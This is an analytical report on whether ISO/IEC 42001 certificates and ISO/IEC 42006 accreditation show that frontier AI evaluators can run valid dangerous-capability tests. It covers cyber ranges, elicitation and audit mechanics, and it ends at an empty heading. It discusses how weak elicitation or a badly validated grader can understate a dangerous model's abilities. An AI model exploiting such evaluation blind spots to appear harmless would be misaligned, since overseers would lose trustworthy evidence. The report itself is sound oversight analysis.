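# Management-system certification and technical testing competence in frontier AI evaluation

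## What certificates, accreditations and test reports each say

Companies that build the most capable AI models increasingly rely on outside organisations to test whether those models could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Very few readers can repeat the tests, so a regulator, insurer or customer who acts on the results (a relying party) has to judge the tester, often by looking for a credential.

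Organisations can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI. A companion standard for the firms that issue the certificates, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. Both are standards for how an organisation operates rather than for testing models.

Demand for some kind of credential is growing. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed under an accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It is less clear who would count as a suitable auditor. Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI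 risk. This criticism concerns independence rather than competence at testing, and an evaluator could have either one without the other.

### The vocabulary

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define its terms in a joint vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000. The vocabulary distinguishes ways of finding something out from the statements issued afterwards (ISO, 2020).

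Testing means determining a characteristic of a thing by following a set procedure. Inspection means examining a thing to decide whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones. In an audit, the assessor gathers information and weighs it against requirements set beforehand. An auditor can audit a product, but the word usually refers to audits of management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work.

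Certification is a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements. Accreditation is also a third party's statement, but ISO reserves the word for statements that an assessor, such as a certification body, inspection body or laboratory, is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Competence is not part of the definition of certification, and what a certificate shows depends entirely on which requirements the certifier checked. Either kind of statement covers only what is within its scope.

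In the strict sense, a third party is independent of whoever provides the thing being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. An outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control performs what ISO calls a first-party activity, as if the company had checked itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. It is arguable when such influence becomes control, but being a separate company is not enough to make an assessor a third party.

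### Two chains of trust

Accreditation bodies are at the top of the system. Many are national, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, and they evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. A single organisation has coordinated this worldwide since 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). Before then, one international body dealt with laboratories and another with certifiers. Accreditation bodies accredit both certifiers, which issue certificates, and laboratories, which issue test reports.

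A management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 depends on two assessments. First, an accreditation body assesses the certification body, the firm that will audit the company, using ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, and the AI-specific additions in ISO/IEC 42006. The certification body then audits the company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001 and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. This arrangement is old, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* lists quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) among the certificates that depend on the same rules for certifiers.

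According to ISO (2015), a management-system certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the requirements, that it can consistently achieve the policy and objectives the organisation has set for itself, and that the organisation has put it into effect. For AI, ISO (2025) defines the management system as the set of elements through which an organisation establishes policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI systems. A company of any size or type can apply, and if only part of a larger company is within the scope, ISO (2023) counts only that part as "the organization".

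The other chain ends in a test report. An accreditation body assesses a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, and the laboratory tests an item and reports what it found. ISO (2017) describes the standard's requirements as a way for laboratories to demonstrate that they operate competently and can "generate valid results". They include requirements on method validation, measurement uncertainty and the contents of the report. The standard also defines proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and an organiser compares their performance against criteria set in advance. LIMSwiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* says the standard has much in common with the ISO 9000 family but adds the concept of competence.

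Under ISO/IEC 17025, any body that performs testing is a laboratory, regardless of how many staff it has. This appears to include organisations that test AI models.

An accreditation body assesses a testing laboratory's competence directly. In management-system certification, it assesses the certifier's competence to audit management systems, and the certifier then gives the company it audits a certificate, not an accreditation. If an AI evaluator holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the accreditation body has accredited the firm that audited the evaluator but has not itself assessed the evaluator's tests.

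ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine things such as installations, processes and services. ISO (2026) published a new edition in March, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it. ISO/IEC 17065, which dates from 2012, is for bodies that certify products, processes or services.

| Standard | Who is assessed | What is assessed | What the assessed body then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
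| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | An organisation that provides, develops or uses AI systems | Its AI management system | A certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 | A certification body for management systems of any kind | Its competence, consistency and impartiality in auditing and certifying | An accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | A certification body for AI management systems | The same, with additional requirements specific to AI | An accreditation (together with 17021-1) |
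| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | A testing or calibration laboratory | Its competence, impartiality and consistent operation, including its ability to produce valid results | An accreditation for its laboratory activities |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | An inspection body | Its competence, impartiality and consistency in inspecting | An accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | A certification body for products, processes or services | Its competence, consistency and impartiality in certifying them | An accreditation |

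Product certification can combine evidence about management systems with evidence from tests. ISO (2012) describes some schemes that combine initial product testing with an assessment of the supplier's quality management and later checks on samples, and others that consist of testing alone. A product certifier may also use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work, but it still has to reach a decision about the product.

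### Frontier evaluators and what they test

A frontier evaluator is an outside organisation that runs or reviews tests on the most capable AI models. Which models count as frontier changes over time; Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 and by its own count has studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Others are private, such as the security company Irregular. Evaluators typically produce dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm.

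In cybersecurity, such a test often takes place on a cyber range. AISI's ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model starts with a foothold and has to complete an attack on its own. The ranges have lacked active defenders, so beating one is not the same as beating a well-defended company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network and has no intentional way in. The testers ran OpenAI's models on it with their cyber safeguards off, to learn what the models could do rather than what the public versions would agree to do. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

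In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular used three sets of tasks, one of them built on real software and hardware. On that set, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

Developers base decisions on such findings. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Based on preliminary evaluations of Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up work on safeguards in response.

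The phrase "cannot rule out" shows why the tester's skill matters so much. A model's success at an attack is fairly good evidence that it has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester gave it poor tools, too little computing time or clumsy instructions. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a report of low scores looks much the same whether the tester is good or bad at it. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems also evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them.

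Brundage and colleagues propose a form of frontier AI auditing that would go beyond testing. Auditors would also verify a developer's claims about safety and security and examine its practices, using deep access to non-public information. The proposal calls for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggests that several organisations could pool their skills where no single one has them all. A management-systems auditor might well have a place on such a team, but that experience alone would not show that they could build or run a cyber range.

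### Three meanings of "certified AI evaluator"

A firm that calls itself a certified AI evaluator could mean any of these things:

- An accreditation body has found the firm competent to audit and certify other organisations' AI management systems.
- A certification body has audited the firm's own AI management system and issued a certificate for it.
- The firm has demonstrated, to someone able to judge, that it can run particular tests on AI models and get valid results.

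In ISO's sense, only the certificate for the firm's own management system counts as certification of the firm. Permission to certify others is an accreditation, as is a laboratory's recognition under ISO/IEC 17025. But few buyers use the terms this strictly, and saying "accredited" instead of "certified" does not help much, since an accreditation may be for auditing or for testing. For example, according to a note on an article by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, where Desai is chief executive, provides "accredited AI assurance services". The phrase does not specify which services the accreditation covers, and a reader who does not know the vocabulary may take it to cover anything the firm does with AI.

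Any of the three claims can be true of an organisation without the others. A large certification firm may have audited hundreds of management systems without ever running a capability test, and a small research group that holds no certificate may be excellent at eliciting dangerous behaviour from models. An evaluator can easily qualify for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, since the standard is open to any organisation that uses products or services with AI in them. An evaluator that uses AI tools for office work would meet that condition even if it had never tested a model.

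Testing competence is specific to a kind of test. An evaluator with a strong record on cyber ranges has shown little about whether it can judge how useful a model would be to someone working with pathogens. The claim "able to test AI" is therefore too broad to check unless it is narrowed to producing valid results on a particular kind of test.

A management credential can be evidence of testing competence without directly examining it, provided that organisations with that competence are more likely to hold the credential than organisations without it. The question is whether a firm's accreditation to certify others, or a certificate for its own management system, gives a relying party good reason to believe that the firm can competently run the tests it sells.

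## What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification bodies

A firm accredited to certify AI management systems has satisfied ISO/IEC 42006 and the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. How much the accreditation shows about the firm's skill at testing depends on what the two standards require of its staff.

ISO sells ISO/IEC 42006, a 31-page document, for 159 Swiss francs, so the source for the clauses below is a free checklist from April 2026, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. NABCB is the Indian board that accredits certification bodies, and its checklist reproduces the requirements of both standards together. An applicant notes where its procedures address each clause, and the board's assessors mark whether it complies.

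Other accreditation bodies also use ISO/IEC 42006. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while the standard was still a draft and now assesses new applicants against the final edition. In the United Kingdom, UKAS has finished its pilot programme and is taking applications.

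### What auditors must know

Clause 7.1 separates the knowledge that every auditor needs from the knowledge that an audit team can hold collectively.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|---|
| General skills (7.1.3.1) | Applying knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and the monitoring and evaluation of an AI management system | Applying knowledge of the technical aspects of the activity under audit; tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system |
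| Standards (7.1.3.2) | ISO/IEC 42001 and the other documents and schemes used in the certification | All the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and their implementation |
| Law (7.1.3.3) | No separate requirement | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| AI terms and methods (7.1.3.4) | AI concepts and terminology, the life cycle of an AI system, governance roles | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where it applies, information security |
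| Client's sector (7.1.3.5) | Its terminology, processes, technologies, risks and business practices; tools and methods for managing AI | Good practice on trustworthy AI in that industry; software development processes |
| Client's products and organisation (7.1.3.6) | No separate requirement | Algorithms, methods and tools of data science and AI, such as machine learning; how the client's structure affects its management system |

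Most of these entries require knowledge, and only the general skills in the first row must include the ability to apply it. An auditor does not need experience in every area of AI, as long as the team as a whole can cover the audit's scope.

The list does not include designing or running tests of a model. The closest entries are the technical aspects of the activity under audit and the methods of machine learning, and a person can understand both without having measured what a model can do. This is reasonable given the standard's purpose, because someone who checks whether a company assesses its AI risks properly has to recognise a good risk assessment but may never need to produce the test results used in it.

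### Experience in numbers

Clause 7.2.2.2 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training at a level equivalent to university
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit
- at least ten audit days, or three management-system audits, within the last five years
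- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing

The clause does not define work "related to AI systems", so a year spent buying AI software for a hospital could plausibly count. The previous audits don't have to involve AI, since the clause gives quality management and information security as examples of suitable systems. The auditor must do these audits under a more experienced colleague, and they must include at least one initial certification or recertification audit and one surveillance audit (a follow-up between certifications).

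ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit, and the certification body must repeat on-site evaluations from time to time. Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that a firm's people can audit, but no corresponding rule requires anyone to observe them testing a model.

These numbers are a little surprising, because the equivalent standard for certifiers of information security, ISO/IEC 27006-1, dropped its numerical requirements for auditors' work experience and training in 2024 (IAF, 2024). BSI, the British standards body, links the specific competence criteria in ISO/IEC 42006 to this being a new certification market. Few people yet have a long record of auditing AI management systems, and an accreditation body can at least check years and hours. But these figures measure exposure to a field, and an auditor may learn nothing about testing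 models from four years in data protection.

Team leaders face stricter requirements. They must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, and must have gained this experience under the supervision of someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Because such people are scarce in a new market, the standard contains a transition rule. For up to two years after the year of publication, participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The standard came out in 2025, so a person can apparently qualify to lead AI management system audits through experience in information security audits until the end of 2027.

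The person who makes the final decision on a certificate may have no technical background in AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that this person did not carry out the audit. A note in ISO/IEC 42006 allows them to have "more general knowledge", without the work experience, training, audit record or current AI knowledge that auditors need. In that case, a different employee with those qualifications must review the audit report. The decision-maker still has to understand the standard and be able to evaluate an audit's outcome. This division of labour is sensible for a decision about whether colleagues have followed a process and gathered enough evidence.

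### Technical experts and outsourcing

A certification body can bring in technical experts to supply knowledge its auditors lack. This is the most obvious way for someone with experience of capability evaluations to join an audit. Under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, experts can advise the team while it prepares, plans and conducts the audit, but they may not act as auditors. An auditor must direct and accompany them, and the certification body and the client must agree on their role beforehand.

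The certification body sets the qualifications an expert must have for each audit, based on the needs of the team and the scope of the audit. An expert on evaluations could make a big difference to an audit, for instance by pointing out that a testing procedure leaves out an obvious step, but the certification body decides whether to include one.

It is also unclear whether the expert's time counts toward the length of an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes technical experts from the calculated duration, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as covering the activities of the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". A certification body that follows the wording of ISO/IEC 42006 could therefore replace a day of an auditor's time with a day of an expert's.

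Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42006 forbids all outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A certification body cannot hire a specialist evaluation company to do the difficult technical part of an audit, but it can hire a person who works for that company, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not treat contracting an individual auditor or expert as outsourcing. The contract must cover confidentiality and impartiality, and the individual must disclose any past or present relationship with the organisation being audited. Frontier evaluation is a small field, so many people with the right experience will probably have worked with the client or one of its competitors.

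### Testing a client and certifying it

Some firms may want to both test a developer's models and certify the developer's management system. The impartiality rules in clause 5.2 do not mention capability testing, so whether a firm can do both depends on what else it does for the client.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, and any entity under its control, from offering consultancy on management systems. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management. The certification body may not give company-specific advice as a consultancy service, or recommend specific solutions for the client's management system, AI systems, or AI-specific processes, services and products. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic information available to anyone. During an audit, it may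 point out opportunities for improvement if it leaves the solution to the client.

Measuring what a model can do is not consulting in this sense. A firm can report, for example, that a developer's model will help write working attack code if the user splits the request into small steps. But if the firm also tells the developer which filter to install, it has recommended a specific solution for an AI system, which a certification body may not do for a client. Developers often want testers to suggest fixes, since these make a list of weaknesses more useful. A firm that wants to keep the option of certifying a developer would have to leave such suggestions out.

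A certification body also may not carry out internal audits for a client it is going to certify, even if it calls the work "inspection, assessment or similar". In an internal audit, an organisation checks its own management system or hires someone to do so on its behalf. Testing a model is not an internal audit, but a service sold as an "AI assessment" is one if it consists of checking whether the developer's risk procedures and records meet ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a gap of at least two years after the end of such work as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality. The same period applies to individual staff who have consulted for the client.

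A firm that tests a client but never advises it still has a conflict of interest if it also certifies that client. Its auditors would have to judge a risk assessment that may depend on test results the firm sold. If the tests were poor, the auditors would have to record a failing that began with their own colleagues. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to identify such threats to its impartiality, including those from its finances and contracts, to document how it reduces them, and to refuse certification where a relationship poses an unacceptable threat. On a fair reading, a firm may test and certify the same client, but it must justify the arrangement to its accreditation body and must not advise the client.

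Accreditors have at least considered combining management-system assessment with product assessment. In the Canadian pilot that Sartoretto describes, one track assessed organisations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the other reviewed individual AI products and services under product certification rules. The aim was to find out how management-system controls connect to evidence about a product.

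The insurance requirement also indicates what a certification body is responsible for. Clause 5.3.2 requires cover in proportion to the client's annual revenue, which could be expensive for a firm that certifies a leading AI developer. According to a note, this cover is for breaches of organisational obligations and is not product liability insurance. It is therefore not intended for harm done by a dangerous model that a tester wrongly found harmless.

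### Clients who withhold code or data

Before an audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information because it is confidential or sensitive. Clause 8.4.2 lists source code, raw data, and records about the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without the missing material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not go ahead until the two sides have arranged access.

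A client can therefore withhold source code and raw data and still receive a certificate, if the certification body judges that the rest is enough. The clause gives no criteria for that judgement. The judgement may often be correct, because an auditor can check whether a company reviews its training data by looking at the records of the reviews. A capability tester, however, needs to run the model, and the clause's examples do not include access to a working model. Neither standard requires the certificate to mention what the client withheld.

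### How long an audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets the audit time, and certification bodies have to use it. NABCB's checklist refers to the annex without reproducing its table, but an audit firm has published figures that it attributes to the standard, in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. They depend on how many people work on AI within the scope of the audit and on what the organisation does with AI. These are some of the rows, in auditor days:

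| People involved in AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Multiple roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A hypothetical evaluator that tests other companies' models for their usefulness in cyberattacks has 24 full-time employees and six half-time contractors, all working on AI. Sensiba counts contractors by their hours, so the six count as three full-time people, and the total of 27 puts the evaluator in the row for 26 to 45 people. If it only uses AI systems, the baseline is 6 auditor days. If it also builds AI tools and supplies them to customers, it has several roles and the baseline rises to 11.5 days. Leaving out the contractors would put it in the row for 16 to 25 people, where the corresponding baselines are 4.5 and 9.5 days.

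The total must include time for writing the report and for the auditors to confer. A certification body can divide the days among the team as it likes but may not reduce the total, and it must schedule extra time if it needs to follow up on failings. But the figures are a starting point. The contents list in a late draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), includes headings for factors that adjust the time and for deviations from the baseline.

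Sensiba's table does not include the number or power of the models an organisation works with. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to consider the risks of a client's products and activities when they set the audit time, so an evaluator that handles especially dangerous material might get a longer audit, but the extra days would still go to auditing rather than technical testing.

### A qualified team that has never tested a model

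Suppose that a certification body sends two auditors to this evaluator for an initial audit of 6 days.

The team leader has a degree and ran a company's IT systems for six years, spending the last year introducing an AI tool for customer service. The leader took a 24-hour course on auditing AI management systems, then qualified through the transition rule by having taken part in every stage of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits over the past three years. These included an initial certification audit and a surveillance audit, and a more experienced auditor supervised the leader's work.

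The second auditor has a degree in statistics and spent five years as a data scientist at a supermarket chain, building models to forecast demand. This auditor took the same course and has spent ten days on quality management audits, again under supervision and including the required types of audit.

Both auditors have studied ISO/IEC 42001, standard AI terminology and the evaluator's line of business. They know what a cyber range is and why testers switch off a model's safeguards. Between them they also know the relevant law, the controls in Annex A, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and software development. The second auditor covers the technical aspects of the activity, and understands machine learning well enough to follow a written description of how the evaluator connects a model to its range and scores the result. The certification body has watched both auditors conduct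 audits and keeps their training up to date.

This team meets the requirements that ISO/IEC 42006 itself spells out, and neither member has ever run a capability evaluation.

The two auditors would work roughly as *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, from the certification body LRQA, describes. LRQA's audits begin with a stage 1 visit, usually lasting two days, to review documents, risk assessments and the choice of controls. If one auditor handled that visit alone, four auditor days would remain for stage 2, when the team checks whether the organisation's practice matches its documents. The "functional testing" that LRQA includes in stage 2 covers documentation requirements, controls, committees, reporting and complaint handling, though readers could easily take the phrase to mean a test of the AI.

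An audit like this might find that no second tester reviewed the results in four of the ten projects sampled, even though the evaluator's procedures require a second tester to review every result. That would be a good reason to trust the evaluator's reports less. But the auditors would probably not notice if the testers had underestimated a model by giving it the wrong tools, as long as the testers had followed the written procedure.

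### Competence for each "technical area"

A defender of the standard can reply that the example leaves out clause 7.1.2, which requires a certification body to go beyond the common list and define the knowledge and skills that an audit team needs for the particular client and for each "technical area" within the scope of the client's management system. A certification body could make dangerous capability evaluation a separate technical area and require at least one auditor to have designed and run such tests. The two auditors in the example would then be unqualified for this client, even if they were highly competent in other areas.

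The reply is a good one because defining these criteria is mandatory. ISO/IEC 17021-1 supports it by requiring a certification body to have access to technical expertise in every technical area where it operates, and to confirm that it is competent to do the work before accepting a client. An accreditation assessor could reasonably ask why a certifier of frontier evaluators employs nobody who understands evaluations in depth.

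The clause does not specify how deep that understanding must be, and the standard leaves the "criteria and depth" of the knowledge to certification bodies. A note defines technical areas by field of AI, such as computer vision or natural language processing, by application, such as fraud detection or healthcare, or by a combination of the two. A certification body could put the imaginary evaluator under "natural language processing, cybersecurity" and send a language-model engineer and an information security auditor. This team would be better than the one in the example, but it might still include nobody who had run a capability evaluation. Another certification body could require five years of evaluation work. Both would have defined criteria, as the clause requires.

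Accreditation bodies could narrow the range by setting areas and levels themselves, but India's NABCB has chosen not to set the areas. Its *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) specifies no sectors and tells certification bodies to define sectors and technical areas according to AI risk, the complexity of the processing and the client's business. It gives the example of a healthcare client that may use a specialised model for oncology, where a general one would do worse. UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* credits ISO/IEC 42006 with supporting "a harmonised approach to technical competence". That description fits the common list in clause 7.1.3, but it fits the technical areas much less well, because each certification body writes its own criteria for them.

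The staff who review a client's application apply those criteria when they decide what competence the audit needs and choose the team. They must know basic AI terminology and the general technologies and risks of the client's sector, but only the auditors and the people who review their reports must know the methods and tools of AI and data science. An application reviewer without that background could easily miss that auditing an evaluator of frontier models requires a specialist. A certification body also has a commercial reason to define criteria that its existing auditors can meet, since experienced evaluators are scarce and it would otherwise have to turn clients away.

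A relying party can ask which choice a certification body made. ISO/IEC 17021-1 entitles the client to the names of the audit team members and, on request, background information about each of them. An evaluator that holds a certificate should therefore be able to say whether anyone on the team had experience with its kind of testing. The certificate does not have to include this information.

A certification scheme could also set the required level of competence, instead of the certification body. Sartoretto reports that a key lesson of the Canadian pilot was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, like those for food safety and timber tracing. Under clause 7.1.2, if a scheme that incorporates ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own competence requirements, the certification body has to apply them. A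 scheme for frontier evaluators could therefore require every audit team to include someone who has run capability evaluations of the relevant kind, and certification bodies working under it could not choose a lower level.

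## What an AI management system certificate says about its holder

An evaluator that never audits anyone can still obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own management system. How much the certificate reveals about the evaluator's tests depends on what the standard requires, how auditors check compliance and whether the certificate's scope includes testing.

### Clauses, controls and objectives

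An organisation must satisfy clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and the Annex A controls that apply to it, according to guidance from the certifier Schellman. The clauses follow the same order as other ISO management-system standards: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The organisation first identifies which AI systems its management system covers and its role in relation to them. Top management adopts an AI policy, and staff assess the systems' risks and effects on people. The organisation then audits itself and corrects the failings it finds.

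Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. An evaluator whose certificate covers its testing service would have to do this for its testers. That provides some assurance, but the evaluator would decide for itself how good they need to be. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that certification assesses the management system and not any person's competence. This is true even when the certified organisation is a sole trader.

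Annex A contains 38 controls, on subjects such as data, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. An organisation compares the controls it needs with this list, then writes a statement of applicability that records which controls it applies and which it leaves out, with reasons. Drawing on their experience as certifiers at Schellman, Manimbo and Sigman write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026) that almost all the controls should apply to any organisation, though the extent varies with its role. For example, a company whose service uses another firm's model may share responsibility for some life-cycle controls with that firm.

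According to NABCB's checklist for ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body's audit must ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment, and that the assessment adequately reflects the client's activities. If testing is within the scope and an evaluator's risk assessment leaves out the possibility of underestimating a dangerous model, an auditor would have good grounds to object.

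The organisation has more freedom in choosing its objectives, because the standard does not list any that every organisation must adopt. The audit must determine whether the management system has achieved the objectives chosen. One evaluator might aim to deliver 90% of its reports on time, while another might aim to retest old models with newer methods to see how often it had underestimated them. Both could obtain a certificate, but only the second would have learned much about the quality of its tests.

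### The two-stage audit

The certification body writes a report after the stage 1 document review and uses it to plan stage 2. In stage 2, the audit team has to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

Auditors must gather evidence through interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documents and records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also allows other methods, so an audit team could ask an evaluator to repeat a test while a technical expert watched, but the standards do not require this for a valid audit.

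The auditors look at a sample of the available information, and their report must say so in a disclaimer. If they find a major failing, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before granting the certificate. A client can be certified while it still has minor failings, as long as the certification body has accepted its plan for correcting them.

A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two. These audits are smaller than the initial one and need not cover the whole system. Because the models it tests improve so quickly, an evaluator might replace most of its test suite in that time and keep the same certificate. It would have to tell the certification body about major changes to its management system and processes, but a new set of tasks run under the same procedures might not count as a major change.

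An organisation may even be able to obtain a certificate before it has much of a record. The AIQI Consortium suggests that a new organisation could pursue certification before it is fully operational, if it can show that it has suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. At Stage 2, auditors still need some evidence that the organisation follows its procedures. A new evaluator could perhaps supply this from internal trials, before any client had relied on its results.

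### Following one control through an audit

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, is the part of the standard closest to testing. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. The control requires an organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for its AI system and to specify criteria for using them. The standard's guidance suggests that these measures could include testing methods, the selection of test data and criteria for release.

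The hypothetical evaluator from the previous section, which tests how useful models are for cyberattacks, might have built an AI system to grade results. The grader reads the logs of a model's attempted attacks and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Under the evaluator's procedure, two employees mark 200 logs by hand before a new version of the grader goes into use, and the new version must agree with them on at least 95% of those logs.

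In stage 1, the auditor asks for the statement of applicability, the written procedure and the part of the risk assessment that deals with wrong grades. The evaluator has all three. In stage 2, the auditor picks three of the last eight versions of the grader and asks for their records. Two of the versions agreed with the employees on 97% and 96% of the logs. The third agreed on only 93%, and the evaluator used it anyway. The auditor interviews the engineer who approved it and watches the employees mark a new batch of logs.

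The auditor would record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) because the evaluator did not follow its own procedure. The evaluator would then have to find the cause and correct the problem. The finding is useful because the evaluator may have reported wrong results to its clients.

If the third version had also passed, the auditor could conclude that the evaluator had defined a check with a criterion and applied it in every case sampled. But the check might still be worthless. If only 10 of the 200 logs contain a successful attack, a grader that marks every attempt as a failure will match the employees' marks on the other 190, which is exactly 95%. The grader will pass, and the evaluator will then report that even a very dangerous model failed every attempt.

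An auditor with a background in statistics could well notice this, and could raise it within the audit's objectives, because the team has to judge whether the management system is effective as well as whether the client follows it. But the control does not set a threshold or require the test data to contain enough successes. An auditor who compared the three percentages with the written criterion would have used an ordinary audit method.

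Other standards could help with this kind of problem. The AIQI Consortium points to ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11 as references for evaluating the performance of AI systems. ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to measure a system's performance at classification, which is a grader's task. An evaluator could write this standard into its procedures, which would give the auditor firmer criteria to audit against. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that the evaluator did so.

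### Tests of other companies' models

The evaluator uses its own grader in its tests of other companies' models. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, so it is not immediately obvious that a certificate could cover those tests.

An organisation that tests AI models could probably be certified, since running a model on a cyber range is using it in the ordinary sense of the word. *AI management standard*, a guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, also includes organisations that manage third-party AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 refers certifiers to the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 for the roles a client can have, and those roles include evaluators of AI systems.

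An evaluator can leave its testing service out of its certificate's scope, though, because a certificate can cover a single department, as the AIQI Consortium confirms. The same evaluator could therefore seek a certificate with any of these scopes, among others.

| Scope | What auditors would examine | What they would have no need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI tools for office work | Rules for approving tools, guidance for staff, handling of confidential data | Any test of a client's model |
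| Development and use of the AI grader | The measures and criteria for checking the grader, and records of their use | The choice of attack tasks and the effort put into elicitation |
| Dangerous capability evaluations of other companies' models | Testing procedures, the competence the evaluator requires of its testers, records of sampled projects | Whether another skilled tester would get the same results |

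The certification body has some power to resist a scope that is too narrow. It must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client has considered links with activities outside the scope. An evaluator could not easily certify its grader while leaving out the engineers who maintain it. But if the AI system is an office assistant, the cyber range is hardly relevant to it, and the certification body would have little reason to insist on including the range.

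If the certificate had the broadest scope, auditors would examine the tests themselves, or at least the records of them. The verification and validation control would still fit awkwardly, because it is meant to establish that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation measures harmful things a model can do, which its developer may never have intended. Auditors would more likely treat the evaluations as part of the evaluator's operations and compare them with its written procedures. They would use the same methods as for the grader and face the same difficulty if the procedure itself was poor.

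Anyone relying on an evaluator's certificate should read its scope first. Manimbo and Sigman write that an organisation ends up certifying a "very explicit scope", which includes its role and names the AI systems covered. If the scope names only an internal chatbot, the certificate has no bearing on the evaluator's tests. If it mentions capability evaluations, the next document to request is the statement of applicability, since the certificate has to identify the version it is based on.

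### Certificates that AI companies hold

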